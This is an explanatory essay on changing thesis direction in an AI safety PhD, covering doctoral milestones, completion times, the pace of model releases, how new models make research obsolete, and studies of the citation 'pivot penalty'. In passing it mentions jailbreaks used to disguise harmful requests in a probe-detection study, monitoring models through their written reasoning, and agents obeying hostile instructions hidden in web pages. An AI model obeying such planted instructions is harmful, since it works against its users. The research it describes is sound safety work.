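# Changing research direction partway through an AI safety PhD

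## The stages of a doctorate and what a change of direction means

A doctorate, or PhD, is the degree a university gives to someone who has done substantial original research and defended it before experts. It usually takes three to seven years. For most of that time, the student follows a thesis line, a connected series of studies meant to supply several chapters of one thesis. A pivot is a change of thesis line after the doctorate has begun, whether the student changes the models under study, the methods or the research question.

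Students in every discipline change research direction. Those in AI safety also do so because the systems they study keep changing during the degree, on a schedule that other people set.

### AI safety and the fields around it

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through accident or misuse. A large part of it is called alignment, which Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes as the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. Universities do only some of this research, and according to Transformer, AI companies and non-profits are doing more and more of it because they have more money or can move faster.

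Many doctoral students in the field started out in one of two older areas, reinforcement learning (RL) or natural language processing (NLP). RL means training a system by rewarding its actions. Before language models, researchers studied it mostly in games and simulations, where a typical safety problem was a boat in a racing game that earned more points by going in circles than by finishing the race. NLP is the study of how computers handle human language, and researchers used to build a separate system for each task, such as parsing sentences or summarising articles. Language-model safety is newer. It aims to prevent harmful or unintended behaviour in large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and then tune to follow instructions, and in agents, which are language models with tools that let them browse, run code and act over many steps. The three areas now overlap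 considerably, because developers use RL to train language models and a single language model can do most of the tasks that once had separate NLP systems.

### From admission to defence

Each doctoral student has one academic responsible for them, called the supervisor, or the advisor in the United States. The university also formally approves a plan for the thesis, a step called the proposal milestone. Its timing varies by country more than almost anything else in a doctorate, so a student who wants to change direction may still be drafting a plan or may already have an approved one, depending on the country.

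Students in the US often start a doctorate straight after a bachelor's degree and spend much of the first two years on courses, qualifying exams and a trial project or two. Usually in the third year, sometimes later, they write a research proposal called a prospectus, defend it before a committee of perhaps three to five academics, and become candidates for the degree. Some departments instead grant candidacy after the exams and hear the proposal a year or more later. The committee later reads the finished thesis, which Americans call a dissertation, and questions the student at a defence, so the people who judge the result are usually those who approved the plan.

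A British doctorate is shorter, and students start their research sooner. Compulsory coursework is light, many students arrive with a master's degree and a research proposal, and funding typically runs for three and a half or four years. The proposal milestone, known as the upgrade or confirmation, usually falls between nine and eighteen months in. The student submits a plan with some early results, and a small panel asks questions about it. At the end, two examiners, one from the university and one from elsewhere, read the thesis and interview the student in private, which is called the viva. The outside examiner has normally never seen the original plan, so a thesis that has moved far from it won't look odd for that reason, as long as it is coherent.

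Doctorates in continental Europe vary by country. Nearly all students hold a master's degree before starting, and in the Netherlands, Germany and the Nordic countries many are salaried employees on contracts of three or four years. Dutch universities commonly hold a go/no-go review around the end of the first year. In Sweden, the student and supervisor keep an individual study plan and revise it as they go. In France, a monitoring committee meets the student every year. German universities leave more to agreement between the student and the supervisor, who often also grades the thesis. Each university has its own rules for reapproving a plan that changes.

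A thesis is either a monograph, which is one continuous book, or a paper-based thesis, which consists of published or publishable papers plus linking text. Students informally call the second kind a stapled thesis. It suits computer science, where people publish at conferences and a student may have several papers out before starting on the thesis. In the linking chapter, an introduction or a synthesis, the student explains what the papers show together. A student who has changed direction has to connect the work from before and after the change in that chapter, and universities differ in what they accept.

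### How long it takes

The most reliable figures come from the United States, where the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistics office, runs an annual census of everyone who earns a research doctorate at an accredited institution. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (2026) reports 58,131 recipients for 2024 (the academic year from July 2023 to June 2024), of whom 1,772 earned their degree in computer science. The computer science graduates took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme to earning the degree, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*.

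Two longer medians are easily confused with the 5.7-year figure. The median was 6.8 years from first entry to any graduate school and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree. The difference comes largely from master's degrees, which 70% of these graduates held. NCSES starts the 5.7-year clock at entry to the master's programme only if the student took that degree at the same university in the same field, or needed it for admission to the doctorate. Otherwise, time spent on the master's counts towards the 6.8 years but not the 5.7. NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives the same median of 5.7 years from programme start across all fields in 2023.

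These medians cover only people who finished, and they reflect conditions from years ago. Someone who graduated in the spring of 2024 after 5.7 years had started in the second half of 2018 and had done most of the degree before ChatGPT came out. It is too early to tell from this census whether students who were in their second year at that point will take longer, because at the median pace they are still enrolled. The three to four years that people quote for Britain and the Continent are periods of funding or employment, which many students overrun, so those figures aren't comparable with the American median.

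### Three sizes of pivot

"Changing direction" can mean anything from using new software to starting a new career. It helps to sort these changes by how much of the original thesis research the student keeps. Three invented students will illustrate the range.

The first student studies whether the reasoning a chatbot writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer. She has two years of results on models from 2023, but newer models write far longer chains of reasoning, and few people still care about the old ones. She keeps her question, her measures and most of her code, and reruns the work on current models. The rerun takes her some months and adds a computing bill, but she can keep her thesis title.

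The second wants to know how an overseer could detect that a model is lying. He planned to have people read transcripts and mark suspicious passages, but as the models improve, his readers do little better than chance. He switches to probes, small classifiers trained on the network's internal activity, to see whether that activity distinguishes true statements from false ones. His question is the same, but the new method requires different skills, and he may need a second supervisor who has them. He can still use his old transcripts to test the probes.

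The third started her PhD to build summarisation systems that don't invent facts. Halfway through, general-purpose language models summarise better than anything she has built, and she no longer wants to work on the problem. She starts again on agents, asking how to stop an agent from obeying hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Because this is a new question, she can no longer use her literature review, her benchmarks or, probably, her approved plan. She keeps her general skills and perhaps the idea that both projects share, which is that a system reads a document and does something with the text that it shouldn't.

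The names of the fields are a poor guide to the size of a move. A student who studied how game-playing systems exploit badly written rewards, and who now studies the same failure in language models trained with RL, has changed the models and possibly the method but kept the question. This may be the smallest of the three moves for the thesis, even though it looks like a change of field on a CV.

Bigger changes of direction involve more people. A funder may have to give prior approval, meaning written consent before a grant's aims or scope change. Other researchers may also receive the new work less well. People who study scientific careers use the term "pivot penalty" for the measured fall in a paper's impact as its author moves further from earlier work.

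### The pace of the models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023, and no model since has led for even 100 days. Epoch counts 17 leaders from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

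The lead has changed at least twice more since June. GPT-6 Astra took it in September with 166 points, two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led, and Hong (2026) was already testing them on the institute's own office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

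The seven-week figure somewhat overstates how often the lead changes, because Epoch counts any rise as a change of leader, however slight, and some of the differences fall within the index's margin of error. If it counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would have lasted moderately longer. But the small increases add up. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 the following April. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared.

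A line of thesis research also doesn't become obsolete every time a new model takes the lead. Many students never use the leading model. Those who want to examine a network's internals need an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained network for download, and the open-weight models on Epoch's list are some way behind the leader. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, scores about 153, roughly the same as Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro the previous November. Open-weight models are superseded more slowly than the leaders, but still much sooner than a student can finish a doctorate. At the rate of the past two and a half years, about forty models would hold the lead during a median American computer science PhD.

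Publishing adds a delay after the experiments are over. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. At the median pace, the lead changes nearly twice in that time.

### One student's calendar

The stages below are typical of British and American doctorates. Both example students began on 1 September 2021, and that September is month 1. The British student has four years of funding, and the American takes the median time to finish.

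| Month | Date | Release | In the US | In the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Second year, courses and first projects | Upgrade just passed or close |
| 19 | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Still before the proposal | Plan approved |
| 30 | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Proposal under way | Halfway through the third year |
| 37 | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models | Proposal approved, fourth year begins | Final year begins |
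| 48 | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Fourth year ends | Funding ends |
| 69 | May 2027 | | Median finish | |

The two students were at different stages when ChatGPT was released. The British student had quite possibly just defended a plan from the summer of 2022, in which chatbots may not have appeared at all. The American student hadn't proposed anything yet, and could include GPT-4 in the prospectus without formally changing an approved plan. This advantage was temporary, because an American proposal from early 2024 predates reasoning models, and its author then has about three years left, during which the field can change again.

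The two students differ most in how much time they had left. If both had decided to start a new line of thesis research the week GPT-4 came out, the British student would have had just under two and a half years of funding to do the work and write it up, while the American, at the median, would have had a little over four years.

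## How new models make a thesis line obsolete

A thesis line can lose its point in at least five ways: a general-purpose model may do the task outright, the systems under study may fall out of use, later results may undercut the method, a better-resourced group may publish first, or AI agents may become able to do the research. These often happen together, but they damage different parts of a thesis, so a student who feels that the work has become pointless should find out which have occurred.

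### A general model does the task

Classic NLP is the best-documented case. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the years in which language models took over their field. One of them, Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, had early access to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. He tried it on the problems from his recent doctoral students' dissertations, and it seemed to him that he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. He formed this impression while playing with the model, and he doesn't describe redoing a whole dissertation.

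Li, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Defining a New NLP Playground*, explain why so many theses were vulnerable at once. A typical thesis improved a single step, such as parsing sentences or planning a paragraph's structure. A model that goes straight from input text to output text skips such steps, so a better parser no longer improves the output. They write that "dozens of Ph.D. theses lost their point", but they don't name any or say how they counted. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that single projects often get scooped, but that ChatGPT did this to entire types of research.

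Liam Dugan, then a second-year doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, remembers that students who had already begun their dissertations "had to pivot hard". Nobody he knew quit, though some dragged their feet or became cynical. Ray Mooney, who runs the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, had a student who considered dropping out because the important work seemed to be moving to industry, but stayed. Quanta Magazine gathered these recollections a couple of years later, and most of the people it chose are still in research or the AI industry. Dugan was describing only his own circle of friends, so his remark can't be used to estimate a dropout rate.

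An AI safety thesis is vulnerable if its main product is a component that a new model can replace. For example, a student might spend two years building a classifier that flags dangerous requests, only for a general model to do the job as well when given a one-page policy. The student would still have a labelled dataset and know a lot about borderline cases, but there would be little reason to use the classifier unless it was cheaper or faster. Theses about how models fail are less vulnerable, because a new model at least gives the student something new to examine.

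### The systems fall out of use

Sometimes people stop using the systems a student studies, even though the task matters as much as ever. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened in machine translation. For more than a decade, the best translation systems were statistical. They combined a table of phrases and their likely translations with a model of which word sequences were common in the target language. Then graphics processors made it practical to train large neural networks, and after a burst of new methods, neural systems swept the annual translation competitions within two years. Google Translate switched to a neural system in 2016, and research on statistical translation quickly faded.

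A student who had started in 2012 on a better way to add grammar to a phrase-based system would have been finishing at about that time. Even if the results were correct, few were useful to anyone building a neural system. According to Saphra and colleagues, the many attempts to build syntax or meaning into statistical translation produced no lasting inventions, and Google's statistical system was still a phrase table when Google retired it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2018, when Google released BERT, an early model of the kind that now dominates. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that researchers dropped a great many projects.

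Students who work on language models see their systems replaced much more often than that, but usually by another language model, so the same prompts, measures and much of the code still work. That is why the invented student who works on chatbots' written reasoning could simply rerun her experiments. A statistical translation researcher in 2016 couldn't do this, because a neural system has no phrase table to improve.

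### The method's premise fails: sparse autoencoders

A student's method can also turn out not to do what people hoped, even when the student is working on current models and a question researchers still care about. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a recent example.

Inside a language model, the activity at any point in the text is a long list of numbers, which we can write as a vector x. Single numbers in the list tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

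x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the space of possible activity, and each z is how strongly that direction is present. In the standard version, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most z values to zero. Researchers hoped that each dictionary entry would then stand for one concept that a person could recognise. In one of the striking early successes, Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and turned it up, which produced a chatbot that brought the bridge into all its answers.

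In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs had failed a practical test, which was to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of a Gemma 2 model. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activity, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat, but further training on conversations closed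 only about half of the gap with the probe.

The team called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They moved most of their effort away from improving SAEs because other groups had found similar results on other tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on 113 tasks and found that building them on SAEs gave no advantage over building them on the raw activity. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

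Researchers who still use SAEs have a reasonable reply. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that the failures come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect or amplify it. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activity, so a probe on the original should do better. They argue that SAEs are useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, such as which features of a headline predict clicks. This fits much of the evidence, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler tools when finding an unexpected flaw in a dataset, which is also a search for something unknown. One of the two successes that Peng and colleagues describe at length is also Movva's own work.

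Image data offers some support for their view. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a 2026 paper, researchers left one kind of fish out of an SAE's training images and took the results as a sign that SAEs could at least detect concepts absent from their training data. Finding an unknown danger in a language model is a very different task.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise further doubts about the standard measures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activity out of 3,200 known directions so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them, and the best recovered 43%. All four still reconstructed the activity well, accounting for 71% of its variance. On real language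 models, SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normally trained ones. That comparison is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the variant that matched the trained SAEs could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

Smith and colleagues still expected to use SAEs to investigate strange behaviour, however, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) made SAEs available for every layer of every model in the Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. The effect on a thesis therefore depends on what the student uses SAEs for. A student whose chapters all propose SAEs with slightly better reconstruction has lost most of the argument, because a good reconstruction score no longer shows that the SAE has found anything real.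 There is much less effect on a student who uses SAEs to generate guesses about a puzzling failure and then tests those guesses some other way.

A failed method can be worth a chapter. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) kept vanishing once the researchers found a strong enough simple method for comparison. They had wanted SAEs to outperform simpler methods, but came to think of a rigorous negative result as a contribution.

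### A bigger group gets there first

At a machine translation workshop in 2005, Franz Och of Google showed a slide on which accuracy rose steadily as the training data grew to well over a trillion words, processed on more than a thousand cores. He had published no new work since joining Google the year before. Saphra and colleagues, one of whom attended, recall established academics worrying about grant applications they had already submitted and PhD students contemplating "the irrelevance of their unfinished dissertations".

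Rivals often publish a student's result first, but the student usually loses only one paper. Google's lead in machine translation was worse because a student couldn't answer it with a better paper the following year. Academic groups lacked the data and the machines, and none won convincingly at translation into English on modest hardware until 2013. By then, anyone who had been a doctoral student in 2005 had graduated or left.

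But Google had closed off less research than it seemed that week. The first version of its new system translated only between Arabic and English, where data was plentiful. Students working on languages with little text, or on how to measure translation quality, still had open problems, some of which remain open today. Similarly, in AI safety, if a company publishes the largest study of some behaviour, a student probably can't produce a larger one. But the student may be able to test the company's explanation, especially if the company releases its models or tools, as Google DeepMind did with its SAEs.

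### Agents that do the research

The newest worry is that anyone with an AI agent will be able to complete several years of planned experiments in a few days. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with research questions from two papers that hadn't yet been published. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

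Two papers is a small sample. The judges knew the pitfalls of their own questions better than an ordinary reviewer would, but they may also have favoured their own approach. Stronger models have also come out since. Even so, the pattern is useful to a student deciding what to worry about. The agents could build and run the experiments, but they didn't produce research that the experts would accept.

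A thesis line is more vulnerable to new models if its main contribution is a large benchmark or a comparison of forty variants of a known method, because much of the value of such work comes from labour that is getting easier to automate. Lines of work with a single score that a computer can check are probably the most vulnerable, because an agent can keep trying variations without anyone's judgement. A thesis whose value lies in a well-chosen question, or in noticing that a standard measure is misleading, is less vulnerable for now. Nobody knows how long that will last, and it would be rash to plan a four-year project on the assumption that agents won't improve. In the meantime, the student can use the same agents, so an experiment that was too laborious to repeat last year may now be feasible.

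### What became of the topics people recommended in 2023

After ChatGPT came out, several groups tried to reassure students by writing down what was left to do. *Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023) was written by 22 members of one laboratory at the University of Michigan, many of them students. They grouped ideas on sticky notes and arrived at 14 research areas and 45 directions. Each had to be big enough for a thesis, affordable for a university, and possible without paying for access to a company's model. Li and colleagues proposed more than 20 further directions. Saphra and colleagues instead drew lessons from the history of translation, and recommended problems that tend to outlast a generation of systems, such as evaluation and languages with little data.

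Complex reasoning was on the Michigan list. At the time, language models made obvious mistakes in arithmetic and logic, and one suggested direction was to combine them with symbolic methods or with tools such as calculators. Reasoning models arrived less than a year and a half later, and in July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A student who set out in 2023 to get a model through multi-step problems would have been overtaken before finishing. Another question under the same heading, how to tell reasoning from the recall of a memorised pattern when the test questions may already be in the training data, remains open even with stronger models.

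Extracting structured information from text, such as who bought which company and when, followed the same pattern as arithmetic. Li and colleagues cited 2023 tests in which language models scored 25 to 68% below much smaller specialised systems on nearly all such tasks, and used this to argue for harder benchmarks. By 2025, De Longueville's *Natural Language Processing vs Large Language Models* described language models that beat earlier systems at this work without any task-specific examples. It is a practitioner's account and doesn't repeat the 2023 tests, so the reversal may not hold for every task. The Michigan group had deliberately left this topic off their list, along with others where models were merely behind, and that choice now looks wise.

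Li and colleagues also asked whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is a valid argument or something it produces to fit a conclusion. This question matters more now that the leading models reason at length and people want to monitor them by reading that reasoning. In December 2025, Google DeepMind still listed differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state among the problems it hoped outside researchers would study.

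Interpretability, which the Michigan group also recommended, is still an open field too, but a particular thesis line within it can fail. A student who took that advice in 2023 and chose SAEs, the most exciting method of the next year or so, would have had a difficult 2025.

The two topics that became obsolete were gaps in performance, which developers had every reason to close. The other two are questions about how models work, which a higher score doesn't answer. Four topics are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference suggests that students can judge a new topic by asking whether anything would be left to find out if the next model did the task well.

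### Unfashionable topics and old results

A thesis line can lose popularity without becoming obsolete. In 2006 a group built a translation system around a neural language model, but the idea only began to gain popularity almost a decade later. The basic design of the neural translators that later became dominant dates from 1997. Saphra and colleagues tell this story to encourage risky research, but they also mention speculative ideas from the same years that failed, so being unpopular is no evidence that an idea is right. Unpopularity doesn't make findings less true either. It mostly means a smaller audience, which can hurt a student who is about to look for a job.

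A result can stay useful after the model it came from is obsolete. Researchers working on statistical machine translation found that translation quality rose by about the same amount each time the training data doubled. Hardly anyone uses those systems now, but researchers later found a similar relationship in large language models. Around 2011, translation researchers also showed that when people compare outputs in pairs, their judgments often don't produce a consistent ranking. Developers now use that kind of comparison to train chatbots, so the finding matters more than it did then. A result that holds on both a 2023 model and a 2026 model is better evidence of a general pattern than a result from the 2026 model alone.

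### A one-week test

Students often can't tell from the news whether their own finding is this durable. They can usually find out in about a week by taking a current model and rerunning the experiment their other chapters rely on. Most thesis lines have only one or two such experiments.

On the first day, the student writes down what she expects to see and how large an effect would mean the old finding still holds, because it's much harder to be honest about this after seeing the numbers. She also runs her old code on the old model, because an updated software library can break an experiment in a way that looks like a change in the model's behaviour. She spends the next two or three days running the experiment on the new model, using a smaller sample if necessary and changing as little else as possible.

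She then needs a simple baseline to compare with, such as a linear probe or a plain request to the current model to do the whole task. She should try to make the baseline win, since that is how the SAE researchers discovered that their early successes weren't real. On the last day she searches for recent work by larger groups and gives an agent a description of the experiment to see how far it gets without help.

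The week is quite realistic for a student who used SAEs on Gemma 2 to detect harmful requests. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* provides ready-made SAEs for a chat model in the newer Gemma 3 family, and she can load one with a few lines of code. Gemma 3 dates from 2025, so the test wouldn't settle whether her finding holds for newer models, but it would show whether it holds one generation later. If she has designed her own kind of SAE, she'll have to train it. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor to train each of theirs, so five versions would take two and a half days. They used models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones wouldn't fit in the week. A study with hundreds of human participants wouldn't fit either, though a pilot with twenty might.

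If the effect holds and the simple rival does worse, the line is still worth pursuing, and the student has a new result to add to the old paper. If the rival does just as well, her question may be fine, but she needs a different method. A missing effect is the hardest outcome to interpret after a week, because the cause could be a badly adapted prompt or an unsuitable setting. Smith and colleagues retrained their SAEs before they believed their disappointing results, and a student should allow another week for the same kind of check. If the effect is still missing after that, it probably belonged to the older models, and she has to decide whether to finish, reduce or leave the line.

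## What studies of scientists who switch topics have measured

Researchers have tried to measure what happens to scientists who change direction, mostly by counting citations. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) introduced the term "pivot penalty" and draws on 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015.

### How to measure a change of direction

Hill and colleagues judge how far an author has moved by what the new paper cites. They count how often it cites each journal, then do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years. This gives two lists of counts, a for the earlier work and b for the new paper. The pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

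pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, we multiply the two counts for each journal and add up the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts, and |b| is calculated the same way for the new paper. The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose a student's earlier papers cite a machine-learning journal 30 times and a robotics journal 40 times. Her new paper cites the machine-learning journal 12 times and a linguistics journal 16 times. Only the machine-learning journal is on both lists, so the dot product a · b is 30 × 12 = 360. The vectors have lengths 50 and 20, so the similarity is 360 / (50 × 20) = 0.36 and the pivot size is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

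Three authors who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scores. A virologist who already worked on coronaviruses scored 0.18. A vaccine researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza scored 0.51. Someone who had modelled crime patterns before turning to forecasting the epidemic scored 0.95.

### How large the penalty is

Among the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% reached the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The average citation percentile also fell, from the 58th for the smallest pivots to the 36th for the largest. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints and found that virtually all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest.

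Part of this gap exists because people who make large pivots differ from people who don't. Comparing papers by the same author is fairer and gives a smaller penalty. For papers from 2010, a move from 0 to 1 on the pivot scale was associated with a fall of 7.8 percentage points in the chance of reaching the top 5%, or 5.3 points when comparing papers by the same author. In another sample, from 2005 to 2010, the fall was 7.5 points overall, 4.1 between papers by the same author, and 3.1 between papers by the same author in the same journal.

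Hardly anyone moves from 0 to 1, though. Papers by authors who stay in their field already have an average pivot size of about 0.5, and papers that enter a new broad field average about 0.7. Applying the 5.3-point figure to that difference of 0.2 gives an expected loss of about one percentage point, from an average chance of 5%. Hill and colleagues estimate a loss of about two points, but they used the comparison between different authors.

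Being early in a career doesn't seem to protect researchers from the penalty. Across all authors, it grew slightly with experience, by about a tenth of a point for each year since the first publication. But when Hill and colleagues compared each author's papers with that author's other work, and kept only authors with exactly five papers in the previous three years, the penalty fell with experience. It was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 in years four to nine and 3.1 after that. The differences between these figures are within the margin of error, so they aren't good evidence that students suffer most. Few students have published five papers in three years, so this comparison also leaves most of them out.

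### When earlier work turns out to be wrong

Scientists choose most of their topic changes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of moving from the reasons for it. Retractions come closer to an experiment because when a journal withdraws a paper, everyone building on it suddenly has a weaker basis for their work. They are also the closest parallel in the data to a line of thesis research that fails.

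Hill and colleagues started with 13,455 retracted papers and found 164,988 authors who had cited one before its retraction. They left out the retracted papers' own authors, whom the retraction might have harmed in other ways. The comparison group was 162,793 authors who had published about as much and had cited other papers from the same journal and year. They then compared how the two groups' work changed after the retraction.

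Relative to the comparison group, the affected authors moved 0.025 further from their earlier work on the pivot scale, and their chance of writing a top-5% paper fell by 0.4 percentage points. Many of them had cited the retracted paper only once, perhaps in passing. Those who had cited it at least twice moved 0.037 further, and their chance fell by 0.7 points. Even these average shifts are small compared with a student's decision to abandon two chapters.

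A smaller study, in psychology, examined a situation closer to the trouble with sparse autoencoders, because nobody had done anything wrong. In 2015 a large project published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies from 2008, and 64 of the attempts failed. Hill and colleagues tracked 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the studies that failed to replicate but had not written them. Their pivot size rose by 0.014, and their chance of a top-5% paper fell by 1.5 percentage points.

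The comparison group consists of people whose line of research was still sound, so these results can't show whether leaving a discredited line was a mistake. That would require comparing authors who left a discredited line with similar authors who stayed in it, and those who stayed may have done even worse.

A calculation by Hill and colleagues also suggests that the move itself wasn't the only cause of the loss. To account for the whole fall after a retraction, a move from 0 to 1 would have to carry a penalty of about 16 percentage points, roughly three times the 5.3 points found by comparing authors with themselves. For the psychologists, the same calculation gives more than 100 points, which is impossible, although the margin of error is very wide. The failure of the earlier work probably also hurt these authors directly, for instance because readers trusted their related papers less,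 so a student in that position would lose something whether or not she moved.

### Moving towards an urgent topic

Students are drawn to new topics as well as pushed out of old ones, and the pandemic offers a test of what happens when a new topic draws people in. Hill and colleagues compared papers on COVID-19 with other papers from 2020. Because citations hadn't had time to accumulate, they judged each paper by the share of its journal's past papers that had reached the top 5% by citations.

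Papers on COVID-19 appeared in better journals than other papers with the same pivot size. But their authors had usually made larger pivots, and the penalty for this cancelled most of the advantage. The COVID-19 teams averaged 1.5 more members than was usual in their field, and unusually many of the collaborators were new to each other. Papers by larger teams and new collaborators tended to do better, but even among these, papers with larger pivots did worse.

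The penalty was less consistent for COVID-19, the urgent topic. Larger pivots were associated with publication in worse journals in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with almost 90% for other papers that year. Some of these fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so chance could account for part of the difference.

Language models are also an urgent topic, so a student who moves to them might expect a similar trade-off. But she has more time than the scientists of 2020, who had to learn a subject and publish on it within months. A student with two years left can spend the first few months learning and find a collaborator who knows the area.

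### Whether the measure fits a doctoral student in AI

The journals a paper cites are a poor guide to research direction in AI, where people publish mostly at conferences. Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. Suppose a student's first papers cite only the 2021 and 2022 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and her next paper cites only the 2024 and 2025 proceedings. The two sets of citations have no journals in common, so her pivot size is 1 even if she is still working on the same question.

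Hill and colleagues recognise this problem. They found no penalty in 10 of 153 fields, and the three largest of these were branches of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware. Larger computing fields showed the usual penalty. The problem could easily hide a penalty in a fast-moving area, since a paper that cites the newest proceedings gets a high pivot size and may also be cited often because it is up to date.

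A student with only one or two earlier papers can also score a large pivot simply because those papers cited few things. Hill and colleagues noticed this with patents, where scores near 1 became much less common once they kept only inventors with a longer record. They also studied only people with at least five works, so their data leave out students who changed direction, published twice and left research, as well as those who stayed with a declining line of research and left because of it.

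Pivot size also depends on the three-year window. If a researcher changes direction once and stays there, her first new paper has a high pivot size, but after three years her papers are compared only with earlier work in the new direction, so her score drops. Hill and colleagues leave these longer-run shifts to future work. These shifts matter to a student because her first paper after a pivot may be her weakest, and she will apply for jobs with later papers too.

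The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, asked one evaluator to assess an earlier version of the paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, quote the evaluator's praise for its strong data and broad applicability. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the evaluator objected that the paper under-explored the benefits of pivoting, that the timing of rewards or changing tastes at journals might explain the result, and that fields might be a better basis than journals.

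The published version reasonably answers some of these objections. The penalty is similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition doesn't explain it, at least within a decade. It also appears when Hill and colleagues measure topic changes using 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals. That check is of little use to an AI student, because a move from RL to language models may not cross a field boundary. The objection about benefits seems to me the strongest for a student, who may care more about finishing a thesis on a live question, or getting a particular job, than about reaching the top 5% by citations.

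### Switching early and late in a career

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied the whole careers of 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared a reference, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. They then calculated how often a physicist's next paper belonged to a different topic from the last one.

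In roughly the first twelve years of their careers, the most productive tenth of these physicists switched topics less often than the rest, and later they switched more often. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less often at every stage. Zeng and colleagues conclude that funders should encourage young scientists to concentrate on their current topics.

That advice goes further than the evidence. As they acknowledge, a young physicist may switch because the problem is too hard to make progress on, in which case the lack of progress causes the switching. Their measure also counts every alternation between topics, so going back and forth between two projects for five years counts as many switches, while replacing one thesis topic with another counts as one. Everyone in the main sample also had a long and successful career. The results were similar for physicists with at least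 20 papers, but many people with doctorates never publish that many.

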